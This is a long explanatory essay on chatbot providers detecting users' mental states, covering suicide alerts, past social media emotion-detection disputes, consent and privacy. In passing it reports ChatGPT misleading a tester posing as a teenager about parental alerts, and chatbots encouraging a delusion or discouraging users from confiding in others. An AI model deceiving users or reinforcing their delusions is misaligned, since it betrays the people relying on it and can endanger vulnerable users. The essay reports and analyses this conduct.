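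That flexibility could save lives, since few attackers are likely to give a chatbot all three details, but it also makes mistakes more likely. After an attack, people can see the warning signs in the attacker's chats, but not how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. If OpenAI reported all of them, police would mostly visit people who posed no danger. The statement doesn't include how many users the company has reported or how many reports proved justified.

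A ban is less intrusive than a police report, but it does little to protect a potential victim. The user loses access to ChatGPT but can continue planning elsewhere, where OpenAI cannot see further warning signs.

The woman with the secret mission would probably not meet the criteria for a police report if she wrote only about racing thoughts and secrecy, but she might if she wrote that the mission required her to hurt her brother. Police could then find a frightened, sleepless woman with no weapon and no real intention of hurting anyone, or they could arrive just in time to stop her from hurting him.

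### Whether intervention helps

The main argument for intervening is that the company may be the only one that knows a user is at risk. If Rottenberg had told a friend what she told ChatGPT, the friend could have called her parents or taken her to a hospital. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to anyone else. When OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, it cited research showing that social connection helps protect people from suicide.

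A more specific argument for telling parents about an eating disorder is that they can help treat it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for adolescents gives parents an active role in restoring the child's weight. Parents can't take on that role if they don't know about the illness. Fewer than one in five people with an eating disorder report ever having received treatment for it.

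This argument holds only if the parent is safe to tell. One of the institute's invented teenagers, a suicidal 14-year-old named Amara, has lost her mother and lives with an abusive father. During the test, she wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert might have gone to the man she feared, and a reviewer who read the conversation could have had a good reason not to send one. OpenAI has considered letting teenagers name a different emergency contact, but only with their parents' oversight, which might not help a girl in Amara's position.

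The case for sending police to suicidal users is weaker. There is evidence that close relationships protect people, but it gives little reason to think a visit from an armed stranger would. Robert Litman estimated that around 96 of every hundred people at high risk of suicide would survive the next couple of years. If police visited all hundred, some of those who would have survived anyway might be subjected to force or hospitalized against their will. This is a strong reason not to send police to everyone a classifier rates as high-risk, though a visit may still be justified when someone describes an attempt already under way.

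Intervention could also make people less honest with chatbots. The fear of involuntary treatment that keeps some people away from helplines could keep them from confiding in a chatbot. If they stop writing about suicide, the company can't see the warning signs, and they no longer have that place to talk. Automatic reports to police would give every user a reason to hold back. Trusted Contact reduces this risk for people who choose it, because they know about the alerts in advance.

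Counting alerts cannot settle these arguments, and OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact includes no results for users whose contacts received a message. Golin wants the company to try parental alerts on a smaller group first and check whether the flags are accurate and whether the alerts lead to better outcomes for teenagers. According to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, Altman acknowledged in October 2026 that experts remain unsure how best to handle suicidal users. Reiley rejected his response and urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died. Those chats could reveal missed warnings, but researchers would also need chats from people who wrote similar things and survived.

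A randomized trial would provide better evidence, but it would have to be large. Suppose that, by Litman's estimate, 350 of 10,000 high-risk users would die within two years without alerts, and that alerts would prevent one death in ten. In a second group of 10,000 with alerts, about 315 would die, and a difference of 35 deaths could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and more if flagged users were at lower risk than Litman's patients. OpenAI has enough users for such a trial, but it would need to match the accounts of suicidal people with death records to learn who had died.

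## Earlier disputes over emotion detection on social media

In 2017, Facebook began asking emergency services to check on users whom its software had flagged as possibly suicidal, eight years before OpenAI considered alerting authorities about suicidal teenagers. Facebook's program was one of five projects that led to public disputes over emotion detection before ChatGPT existed.

| Project | What went in | What came out | Who used it |
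|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's news feed experiment (2012, published 2014) | Words in users' and friends' posts | Whether a post or a person's writing was positive or negative | Facebook and Cornell University researchers |
| Samaritans Radar (2014) | Tweets | A guess that the writer was struggling to cope | Followers who had signed up for alerts |
| Facebook's research in Australia (leaked 2017) | Young people's posts, pictures and other activity | Feelings such as stress and insecurity | At least one advertiser |
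| Facebook's suicide detection (from 2017) | Posts, comments and live videos | Possible suicidal thoughts | Facebook's reviewers and emergency services |
| Crisis Text Line and Loris (ended 2022) | Text conversations with people in crisis | Software that recognizes sentiment in chats | Customer service agents |

### Facebook's news feed experiment

Facebook wanted to know whether friends' cheerful posts made its users feel bad, as some 2011 studies had suggested. For one week in January 2012, it hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in the journal PNAS.

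The software hid posts containing at least one positive word from one group and posts containing at least one negative word from another. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the person's user ID. For two comparison groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. Because 46.8% of posts contained positive words, people who had 10% of their positive posts hidden were compared with people who had 4.68% of all posts hidden. The hidden posts remained visible on friends' own pages.

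The software looked for words on a list, so "I'm not happy" would have counted as positive because it contains "happy". The researchers never saw the text. They compared how often each group used positive and negative words in its own status updates.

The differences were tiny. For every 10,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and four more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones. The standardized effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a more noticeable change.

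Kramer and colleagues argued that even such small effects matter on a site as large as Facebook, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But the researchers didn't ask anyone how they felt. Someone with fewer cheerful posts to answer may write fewer cheerful words without being any sadder. The researchers anticipated this objection, noting that people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words, which copying alone wouldn't explain.

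Most of the anger concerned consent. The researchers had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy. US federal rules for research on people generally call for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow them. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma (2014), the journal's editor in chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent, but the journal did not withdraw the paper.

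Cornell's account of its role doesn't quite match the paper. In a statement that *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces, the university said Hancock and Guillory had analyzed results from research Facebook had already conducted. According to the paper's list of contributions, all three authors designed the research, and only Kramer, who worked at Facebook, analyzed the data. If the two Cornell researchers helped plan the experiment, the ethics board had more reason to review it.

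The bioethicist Eric Meslin thought virtually every social platform was doing something similar. Facebook had drawn criticism by publishing its study, and he warned in Relias Media's *Special Report* that attacking the company over the study could "drive research underground".

In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer announced in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) that research on deeply personal matters such as emotions would now need an enhanced review before it began. Facebook's own senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would conduct the review. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook promises stricter research guidelines* pointed out that Facebook did not promise to ask users for consent before experimenting on them.

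### Samaritans Radar

Later that month, the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free web app for Twitter users. The app searched the tweets of people the user followed for particular words and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the user a link to the tweet with advice on how to respond. Samaritans (2014) described the app as giving users a second chance to see worrying tweets they might have missed.

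The app did not notify people when a follower signed up to monitor their tweets. They could opt out by sending Samaritans a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they knew the app existed.

Radar's alerts went to followers who could already see the tweets, but they added a judgment about the writer's state of mind and prompted followers to look at a particular time. That could help a friend, but it could also help a bully choose the worst moment. Samaritans later acknowledged that critics had raised this danger, and that they also feared people would censor their tweets and lose a place where they found support. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported that some said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

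Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, within two weeks of its launch, and apologized a week later. In March 2015 it closed the app permanently (Civil Society, *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*, 2015) and deleted all the associated data. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids Radar's main fault by letting the person at risk choose who receives the alert.

### The leaked advertising document

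In May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a confidential 23-page document from Facebook's Australian office. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the document described how Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity in real time to determine when people as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". The company could also identify when young people needed "a confidence boost". Cabulea (2017) reported in *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* that the analysis drew on data from more than six million young people.

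In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the story misleading and said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had skipped its review process. If this was the process announced in 2014, which expressly covered emotions, it had failed in less than three years.

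Even if that denial was entirely true, advertisers could still exploit the research. For example, if a cosmetics company learned from a report that teenagers feel worst about themselves on Sunday evenings, it could buy ads for those hours without a special tool and without knowing how any particular teenager feels.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on policy at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, went much further when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, she said Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure, and that it shared this with advertisers. She said that when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, it was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product. In her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said the data also included private conversations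 with friends, and financial and health data from brokers.

She worked at Facebook at the time, though not in a technical role, and the documents she cited are weaker evidence than her testimony. One was a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from people's messages. Another was marketing research from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions". They show that Facebook was interested in the idea, but a patent application doesn't prove that a company used the method.

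Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published an exchange between two Facebook executives about how to respond to The Australian's story. Joel Kaplan, a policy executive, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or by how they felt. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." The exchange suggests that the two executives were less sure than the public statement implied, but it doesn't prove that Facebook targeted anyone that way.

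Grassley's office later obtained a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. The study, whose intended audience included agencies and brands, examined which emotional triggers lead young people to share material from brands. In a letter published in his office's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), Grassley and two other senators said this appeared to contradict the 2017 denial. The study doesn't clearly contradict it, because a study of 1,000 respondents isn't a tool for targeting millions of users.

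The dispute remains unresolved. Meta has continued to cite its 2017 statement, and in March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley wrote that the company still hadn't fully answered questions about emotion-based ads for teenagers.

### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook started using software to look for suicidal users in March 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and eventually scanned nearly every post. It announced a wider rollout that November. Rosen (2017) explained in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the software looked at the text of posts and at friends' comments, since replies such as "Are you ok?" can be strong indicators. The software also helped find worrying live videos that nobody had reported.

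Trained reviewers then looked at what the software had found. They could suggest a helpline or a friend to talk to, or contact emergency services. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, reported that automatic detection had led to more than 100 checks by first responders in one month. About a year later, Facebook said it had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people over the previous year.

John Draper, who directed the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, praised Facebook as "way ahead of the pack". The Lifeline had advised Facebook and received funding from it, according to a summary by Advisory Board (2019). The summary also cited a critic who called the system "black box medicine", and reported health law scholar Mason Marks's view that Facebook was practicing medicine because its software could lead to mandatory psychiatric evaluations. In a 2021 update to *Taking More Steps To Keep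 The People Who Use Instagram Safe* (Mosseri, 2019), Meta stated that its algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition. Marks's argument, however, concerned what could happen to users, regardless of the company's intent.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), Marks warned that suicide prediction could lead to needless confinement, violent encounters with police, the transfer of sensitive data to advertisers and even an increase in suicide risk. He first urged Facebook to share its predictions with medical researchers and computer scientists so they could check whether the predictions were fair and accurate. By May 2019, he had concluded in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* that the benefits were unclear and that Facebook should do less of this monitoring.

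Others wanted research standards rather than less detection. According to CBS News, biostatistician Ian Barnett and psychiatrist John Torous argued that Facebook should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. In his reply, *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, James Toomey called the argument for regulating the system like medicine "misguided and alarmist".

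Facebook counted the people whom first responders reached, and some of them may be alive because of those visits. To judge the system, researchers would also need to know how many visits were mistakes, what happened to people afterward and how many suicidal users the software missed. Facebook's numbers don't include this information, and neither does OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact.

The European Union was the exception. Rosen wrote that Facebook was leaving it out "at present" and told Fortune (2017) that the reason was "sensitivities", which he declined to discuss. Becker's Hospital Review attributed the exclusion to Europe's strict privacy protections. Some form of the restriction lasted for years. In April 2022, Instagram, which Meta also owns, began sending UK posts flagged by its software to human reviewers, after discussions with the health department and the data protection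 regulator. An update to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) says the company already did this everywhere else outside the EU.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis. It helped create Loris.ai, a company that used anonymized conversations from the helpline to develop customer service software. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported that the software helped agents understand sentiment in chats.

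Truth or Fiction quotes an earlier blog post in which Crisis Text Line described itself as the majority shareholder in Loris and said the two shared a founder and chief executive. The helpline hoped to improve its own finances through the company, and asked why a charity should sell T-shirts "when you can sell the thing your organization does best".

Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later. EPIC (2022), a US privacy group, had supported the helpline's efforts to share anonymized data with academic researchers, but it said that using such private messages for commercial research was unethical, however thoroughly they were anonymized. Texters had received a consent document about data sharing, but someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to read such a document closely, and Silicon Republic reported that critics doubted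 texters had understood it.

Crisis Text Line's board changed its mind about sharing data. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd explained that the organization had concluded it was "wrong to share texter data".

Trujillo (2025), Crisis Text Line's current chief executive, later wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020 and that the helpline never made money from the relationship. The helpline required Loris to return or delete the data. Trujillo doesn't mention what happened to the software Loris had already developed with the data, and deleting conversations doesn't remove what a model has learned from them.

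### Which reforms lasted

The clearest lasting changes were decisions to end a project. Samaritans never brought Radar back. Crisis Text Line has remained separate from Loris, and according to Trujillo, an ethics board has overseen Crisis Text Line's in-house research since 2023. Texters can ask the organization to delete their conversations by texting DELETE.

Facebook's internal review did less well. After the 2017 leak, the company also updated its policy on requests for new advertising segments, and in July 2025 Meta referred Grassley's staff to that policy. It is unclear how often the policy has stopped a request. In July 2026, two former employees alleged that Meta had told them to avoid research that could expose it to liability under US children's privacy law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety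 Risks* (2026). If the allegation is true, Meslin's fear has partly come true in a worse form, because avoiding the research leaves no findings that could leak.

The rules are still unsettled outside the companies. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, a 2025 paper, cites the news feed experiment as one of several reasons social media research needs clearer ethical guidelines.

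Suicide detection expanded despite the criticism. In February 2026, Instagram said it would start alerting parents when their children search for suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court, Instagram says it will start*).

### What is different about chatbots

Chatbot providers have far more text to work with. Participants in Facebook's week-long experiment wrote an average of about 200 words each in status updates. Allan Brooks's transcript with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over several weeks, including the chatbot's replies. A language model can also use the context of a conversation, unlike a method that relies on a list of happy and sad words.

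But a chatbot provider can't use comments from worried friends, which were one of Facebook's best signals. When friends saw a worrying post and asked whether the writer was all right, Facebook's software used their concern as evidence. The woman with the secret mission has told only a chatbot, so no friend's comment can confirm or correct the classifier's guess. Nobody else is likely to notice a problem either, which makes detection more valuable than it was on Facebook. The inference is also more intrusive, because she didn't choose to tell anyone else.

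A chatbot can ask a user what she means before anyone else gets involved. Samaritans Radar couldn't do that, so it might have alerted a follower about a song lyric. Being able to reply also gives a chatbot more influence than a news feed. Facebook's 2012 experiment changed which posts from friends appeared in users' feeds, while a chatbot writes half of the conversation and can encourage a delusion for weeks. The experiment's tiny effects are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot can improve or worsen someone's mood.

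A dispute like Crisis Text Line's would also be harder to end at a chatbot company. The helpline could cut off Loris because Loris was a separate business. A chatbot provider may use the same conversations to protect users, train models and sell ads, with only its own internal rules separating these uses. Meta already uses conversations with its chatbot to personalize ads. In August 2025, three US senators asked Meta how it refers children to help when its chatbots identify them as at risk of self-harm (Schatz, Britt and Welch, 2025). They next asked whether Meta would commit to not allowing targeted ads for anyone under 18.

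Chatbot companies also experiment on their users. OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT by how often people came back, whereas Facebook measured the emotion in what people wrote. If OpenAI had also counted signs of distress, it might have learned which version was harming people. But it would have had to classify private conversations, possibly without users knowing they were in a test, and would have faced the same objection about consent as Facebook. A company that doesn't count signs of distress avoids that objection, but it still gives people different versions and doesn't find out which one makes them worse.

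## What users know and whether they have consented

Facebook's researchers treated acceptance of a data policy as informed consent to an experiment on users' emotions. Chatbot users also accept terms when they open an account. Under the usual standards of medical and research ethics, which are separate from legal requirements, accepting those terms counts as consent to mental-state inference only if users receive the relevant information, understand it, have a real choice, and can change their minds later.

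For the woman with the secret mission, this would mean that she knew before her first late night that software might check her messages for signs of mania, and understood what could happen as a result. She could have refused and still used the chatbot, and she could have had the results erased later.

### What providers disclose

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, tried to learn from public documents what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do with their users' chats. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links, then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked there. This gave them 28 documents, including six for OpenAI.

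In nearly every case, a secondary document described practices that the main policy left out. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents. King and colleagues concluded that all six companies train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself.

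The study examined training, so it doesn't show how well companies disclose mental-state inference. But five Stanford researchers found it hard to work out how companies train on chats, even though the practice is widely discussed. OpenAI has described its distress taxonomies and safety summaries mostly in announcements and help articles, which few people would look up before confiding in ChatGPT.

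The wording of the settings also confuses users. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. He found that providers use phrases such as "help improve" to cover several different activities, including training new models, fixing faults and building safety classifiers. A user who switches off a "help improve" setting may not know whether this also stops her chats from being used to build the next distress classifier. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warns users about this in the chat interface.

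### What users understand

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Seventeen participants had only vague ideas about how companies store or use what users write, and 13 had never read a privacy policy.

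Seven believed that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, or similar rules protected their chats. One woman assumed that ChatGPT's terms promised confidentiality because her therapists had always given her confidentiality papers to sign. HIPAA covers certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither.

The interviewees also found it easier to imagine the theft of a credit card number than the misuse of what they had told a chatbot about their anxiety. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". One man had told a chatbot about struggles with his weight that he didn't want to burden his wife with, yet he worried about hackers mainly if the chats included a credit card number or his children's school. Thirteen interviewees feared that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders, but people with such fears seldom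 did anything to protect themselves.

A sample of 21 volunteers can't show how common these beliefs are. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, but he calls the evidence thin overall. He found no large, nationally representative study of what people believe happens to their conversations.

### Refusing and withdrawing

About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed couldn't afford or access professional care. One, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends and few psychologists nearby, and her family didn't understand her difficulties. If she accepts a chatbot's terms because she has nobody else to talk to, her acceptance is weak evidence that she agrees with them.

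The available controls mostly govern whether chats are used for training. ChatGPT users can opt out and keep their chat history, but Gemini users who turn off the equivalent setting generally lose theirs. If Claude users allow training, Anthropic stores their chats for five years instead of 30 days, unless the users delete them. None of these settings lets users opt out of safety checks, such as those behind OpenAI's safety summaries.

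Users who have opted out of having their chats used for training can also undo that choice by accident. Christakis found that on ChatGPT and Grok, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply can make the whole conversation available for training. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a comforting answer probably doesn't intend to share the confession that came before it.

Withdrawing consent is harder still. After a user deletes a chat, some providers keep it for up to three years if a person has reviewed it, and a model already trained on it may retain what it learned. Users can see and delete their own chats, but they can't ask a company to erase a label they don't know about.

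### Consent during a crisis

A diagnosis doesn't by itself make someone unable to consent. Clinicians usually ask whether a person can understand and weigh a particular decision at a particular time. In an ordinary week, the woman with the secret mission might understand a notice about mental health checks. On her fourth night with little sleep, she might accept anything, or be sure such rules don't apply to people with her mission. If she believed someone was persecuting her, a notice saying software was checking her messages for psychosis could seem to prove it.

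The company can't easily make an exception for users who are too ill to consent to inferences about their mental state, because it would first have to make such an inference to identify them.

People who are merely distressed may understand the risk and accept it anyway. Kwesi and colleagues call decisions in which the need for relief outweighs privacy "emergency privacy trade-offs". Seven interviewees who took no precautions recognized that sharing could harm them but cared more about feeling better right away. None of the 21 interviewees wanted to stop using their chatbot. One woman said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN" (a tool that hides a person's internet address).

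Nine interviewees wanted chatbots to detect when a conversation turned to mental health and then offer privacy warnings or a self-deleting chat. A chatbot would have to make some of the same inferences that worry people to do this. This suggests some users would welcome detection if it gave them more control, but wanting a privacy prompt does not mean agreeing to have a label about their mental health stored.

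Companies could ask for consent while people are well, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact. Asking early works best for people who know they are prone to crises. Someone who has never been manic has little reason to think hard about a question on mania when opening an account to get help with a spreadsheet.

### Minors

King and colleagues point out that children can't legally consent to having their chats used for training. The companies' policies on this differed in May 2025. Microsoft didn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 without explaining whether they treated teenagers differently, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Anthropic accepted only adults but didn't check ages when people signed up.

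Asking parents instead for permission to check a teenager's chats for signs of depression could alert them to something the teenager had kept private. Most young people who use chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody, and those who have are more likely to confide in friends than in trusted adults such as parents, teachers or doctors, according to AJMC, a journal on managed health care. Alerting a parent might be dangerous for a teenager like Amara, the invented 14-year-old with an abusive father.

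Even when a parent decides, the teenager can still receive an honest explanation. ChatGPT instead misled a tester posing as a 16-year-old about alerts to her parents.

### One sentence, three listeners

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain users' mistaken belief in medical confidentiality. She argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

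Suppose the woman says, "I've slept four hours since Sunday and I've never thought so clearly."

| Listener | What she could reasonably expect | What would break the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Questions, a note in her file and confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger | Telling her employer |
| Friend | Concern, and perhaps a call to her sister | Posting the remark online |
| Chatbot | A helpful reply, but there is no settled rule about what else may happen | Disputed |

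The friend's call to her sister might be kind, while the same call from the therapist could breach confidence. The words and the sister are the same in both cases, so a list of sensitive topics can't determine whether the disclosure was acceptable. In a passage that Kwesi and colleagues quote, Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin argue that sharing information violates privacy only when the sharing is inappropriate, so secrecy isn't the test either.

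The theory is harder to apply to the chatbot. Some users expect the norms of therapy, while the company's terms treat the conversation as customer data. If expectations alone set the norms, a company could weaken them by getting people used to being profiled, so Nissenbaum also judges a new practice by whether it serves the purposes and values of the setting. But people use the same chat window to talk about grief, prepare tax returns and write love letters, so they may disagree about what the setting is.

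### Safety and profit

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could conclude from their chat histories. Their software extracted facts from a person's messages, drew conclusions from those facts, and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 conclusions in total. Each participant chose six, and the software usually added six more that it classified as especially sensitive.

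The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort also depended on who would use the conclusions and why:

| Use | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot company improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools take actions for the user | 2.34 |

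The participants had chosen to deal with the chatbot company and saw its use of the conclusions as part of that bargain. They were a small, young group who knew a lot about AI. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so it's unclear whether participants disliked advertisers or advertising itself. The researchers didn't ask about safety checks.

In a British survey, *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) asked 183 social media users about software that would look for depression in Facebook posts so that mental health charities could advertise to people who needed them. Among those who answered, 60% supported the idea, 44% would consent to it for their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable if it happened without their explicit consent.

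Permission seems to have mattered more to these people than who was advertising. On a five-point scale with 3 as neutral, their comfort with the analysis averaged 2.79 if it served mental health charities and 2.44 if it served brands. The researchers recruited partly through charities, and 62% of respondents had had depressive symptoms serious enough that they considered seeking help. The sample therefore included many of the people such a program would be meant to reach. Respondents were judging advertisements, though, and might be more willing to accept detection that could prevent a suicide.

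Australians broadly accepted research on using AI and security cameras to prevent suicide, according to *Attitudes Among the Australian Public Toward AI and CCTV* (2024), and people with personal experience of suicide were more accepting. Respondents worried about racial bias and how police would respond. In the United States, nearly 600 adults reported low comfort with emotion-detecting AI in all 11 settings they rated, according to UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025). They found it most acceptable in health care, while social media and consumer research were among the settings that made them particularly uneasy.

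These results fit the idea that people accept detection for safety more readily than for profit, but no large survey appears to have tested this directly with chatbot users. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, cited by Christakis, 5% accepted the sale or sharing of chatbot data for purposes such as targeted advertising. But 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, which would seem to rule out safety summaries too.

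A better survey would describe the same inference to everyone and vary only its use. Roemmich and Andalibi designed such a study in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, with short scenarios covering 14 purposes for emotion detection in those settings.

### Conclusions nobody can foresee

The main objection to relying on consent is that people can't agree to inferences they can't foresee. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a chatbot to help her email her manager to ask for sick leave. She knows she has disclosed the request, but she may not realize that a model could also infer her position at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. A later model might infer more from the same email.

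Participants were less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were surprised by them. They gave an average comfort rating of 3.17 to intrusive conclusions they had expected and 1.74 to those they had not. One woman, on seeing that the software had inferred she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected anyone to reach it from her chats. A company could reduce such surprise by warning people in advance, which might make them more comfortable without making the practice any fairer.

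People can consent to a test without knowing its result, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't know what it will find, but she knows who will examine the blood, why, and roughly what might happen next. Similarly, a user could agree to let a company check her messages for suicidal intent, change the chatbot's replies if it finds any, and delete the result after a week. She wouldn't need to predict which sentence would trigger the check. If she only agrees that a company may use her messages "to improve our services", she gets none of those limits, and the objection is much stronger.

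Even narrow consent from a user doesn't cover other people. If a user describes her brother's hallucinations, the provider can infer something about his mental health, even though he may never have used a chatbot.

### Detection without consent

Some people argue that preventing a death matters more than obtaining consent. D'Hotman and Loh (2020), in *AI enabled suicide prediction tools*, note that many people at risk of suicide avoid doctors because they fear stigma or forced treatment. Others don't realize they are in danger. An opt-in system would miss many of the people it was meant to help. Orr, van Kessel and Parry (2023), in *Ethical Suicide Prevention in an Artificial Intelligence Driven Society*, also see an ethical need for more effective suicide prevention.

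Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without their consent, on the assumption that most would want to live. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because a doctor knows which patient is in danger, while a provider has to check the messages of hundreds of millions of people to find the few who are. Defenders of these checks can answer that an automatic check does very little harm to everyone else if the software keeps nothing about them, but this argument weakens as the company keeps more records.

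Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only what helps to prevent the death. That can include scanning a message, changing the reply and perhaps keeping a brief note in case the danger returns. It does not justify using that note to choose an advertisement or set a price, since neither protects the user. Nor does it justify looking for mild loneliness or attachment to a chatbot, which rarely threaten anyone's life.

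It is harder to judge whether a company should use a suicidal person's conversation to train a better suicide classifier. The classifier could save someone else, but the person in the conversation gains little. Medical researchers would normally need either that person's consent or an ethics board's permission to proceed without it.

The argument also assumes that detection prevents deaths, which nobody has yet shown for chatbots, and that the fear of forced treatment won't drive people away from chatbots the way it drives them away from doctors. A company that checks for suicidal intent without asking for consent can still tell every user that it does so, even if it doesn't let them refuse.

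### Whether to tell people

If a company concludes that a user may be manic, she has a strong claim to be told. She could then correct a mistake, see a doctor or stop using the service, and it seems unfair for a company to draw a conclusion about her mental health that she can't see. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to be able to tell the chatbot that a conclusion was wrong, because she had asked about the subject only once. Another valued seeing patterns in his behavior that he hadn't noticed, and compared the result to a journal.

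But even accurate conclusions can upset people. A third participant read one about how she had persevered through caregiving and demanding coursework, and it brought back memories of that time. She was also shocked by how much she had told OpenAI. She had chosen to look at the conclusions as part of a research session and could skip any she found too sensitive. A user who received an unrequested message saying that she showed signs of psychosis would have neither protection.

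The message would also often be wrong. In the earlier hypothetical example with 99% specificity, a company that told everyone it flagged would send about seven false warnings for each correct one. Some people who were falsely warned would dismiss the message. Others might believe it, especially if they already trusted the chatbot more than their own judgment, and begin to treat ordinary excitement or sadness as a symptom.

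Before genetic testing, clinics often ask patients which results they want to hear, so that people can choose not to learn about a disease they can't prevent. A chatbot company could ask a similar question when someone opens an account, because asking only after the software has found something would reveal that there was a finding. Unlike a gene, though, a person's mental state can get worse in response to a frightening message about it. Silence is also hard to justify when someone is in acute danger, since they may need help immediately.

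Telling a user what the software observed may be kinder and more accurate than giving her a label. She can check a statement like "You've written here after 3 a.m. for five nights and said you can't slow down," whereas "You may be manic" requires her to trust a classifier. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants used the messages behind each conclusion to work out why the software had gone wrong and what to correct.

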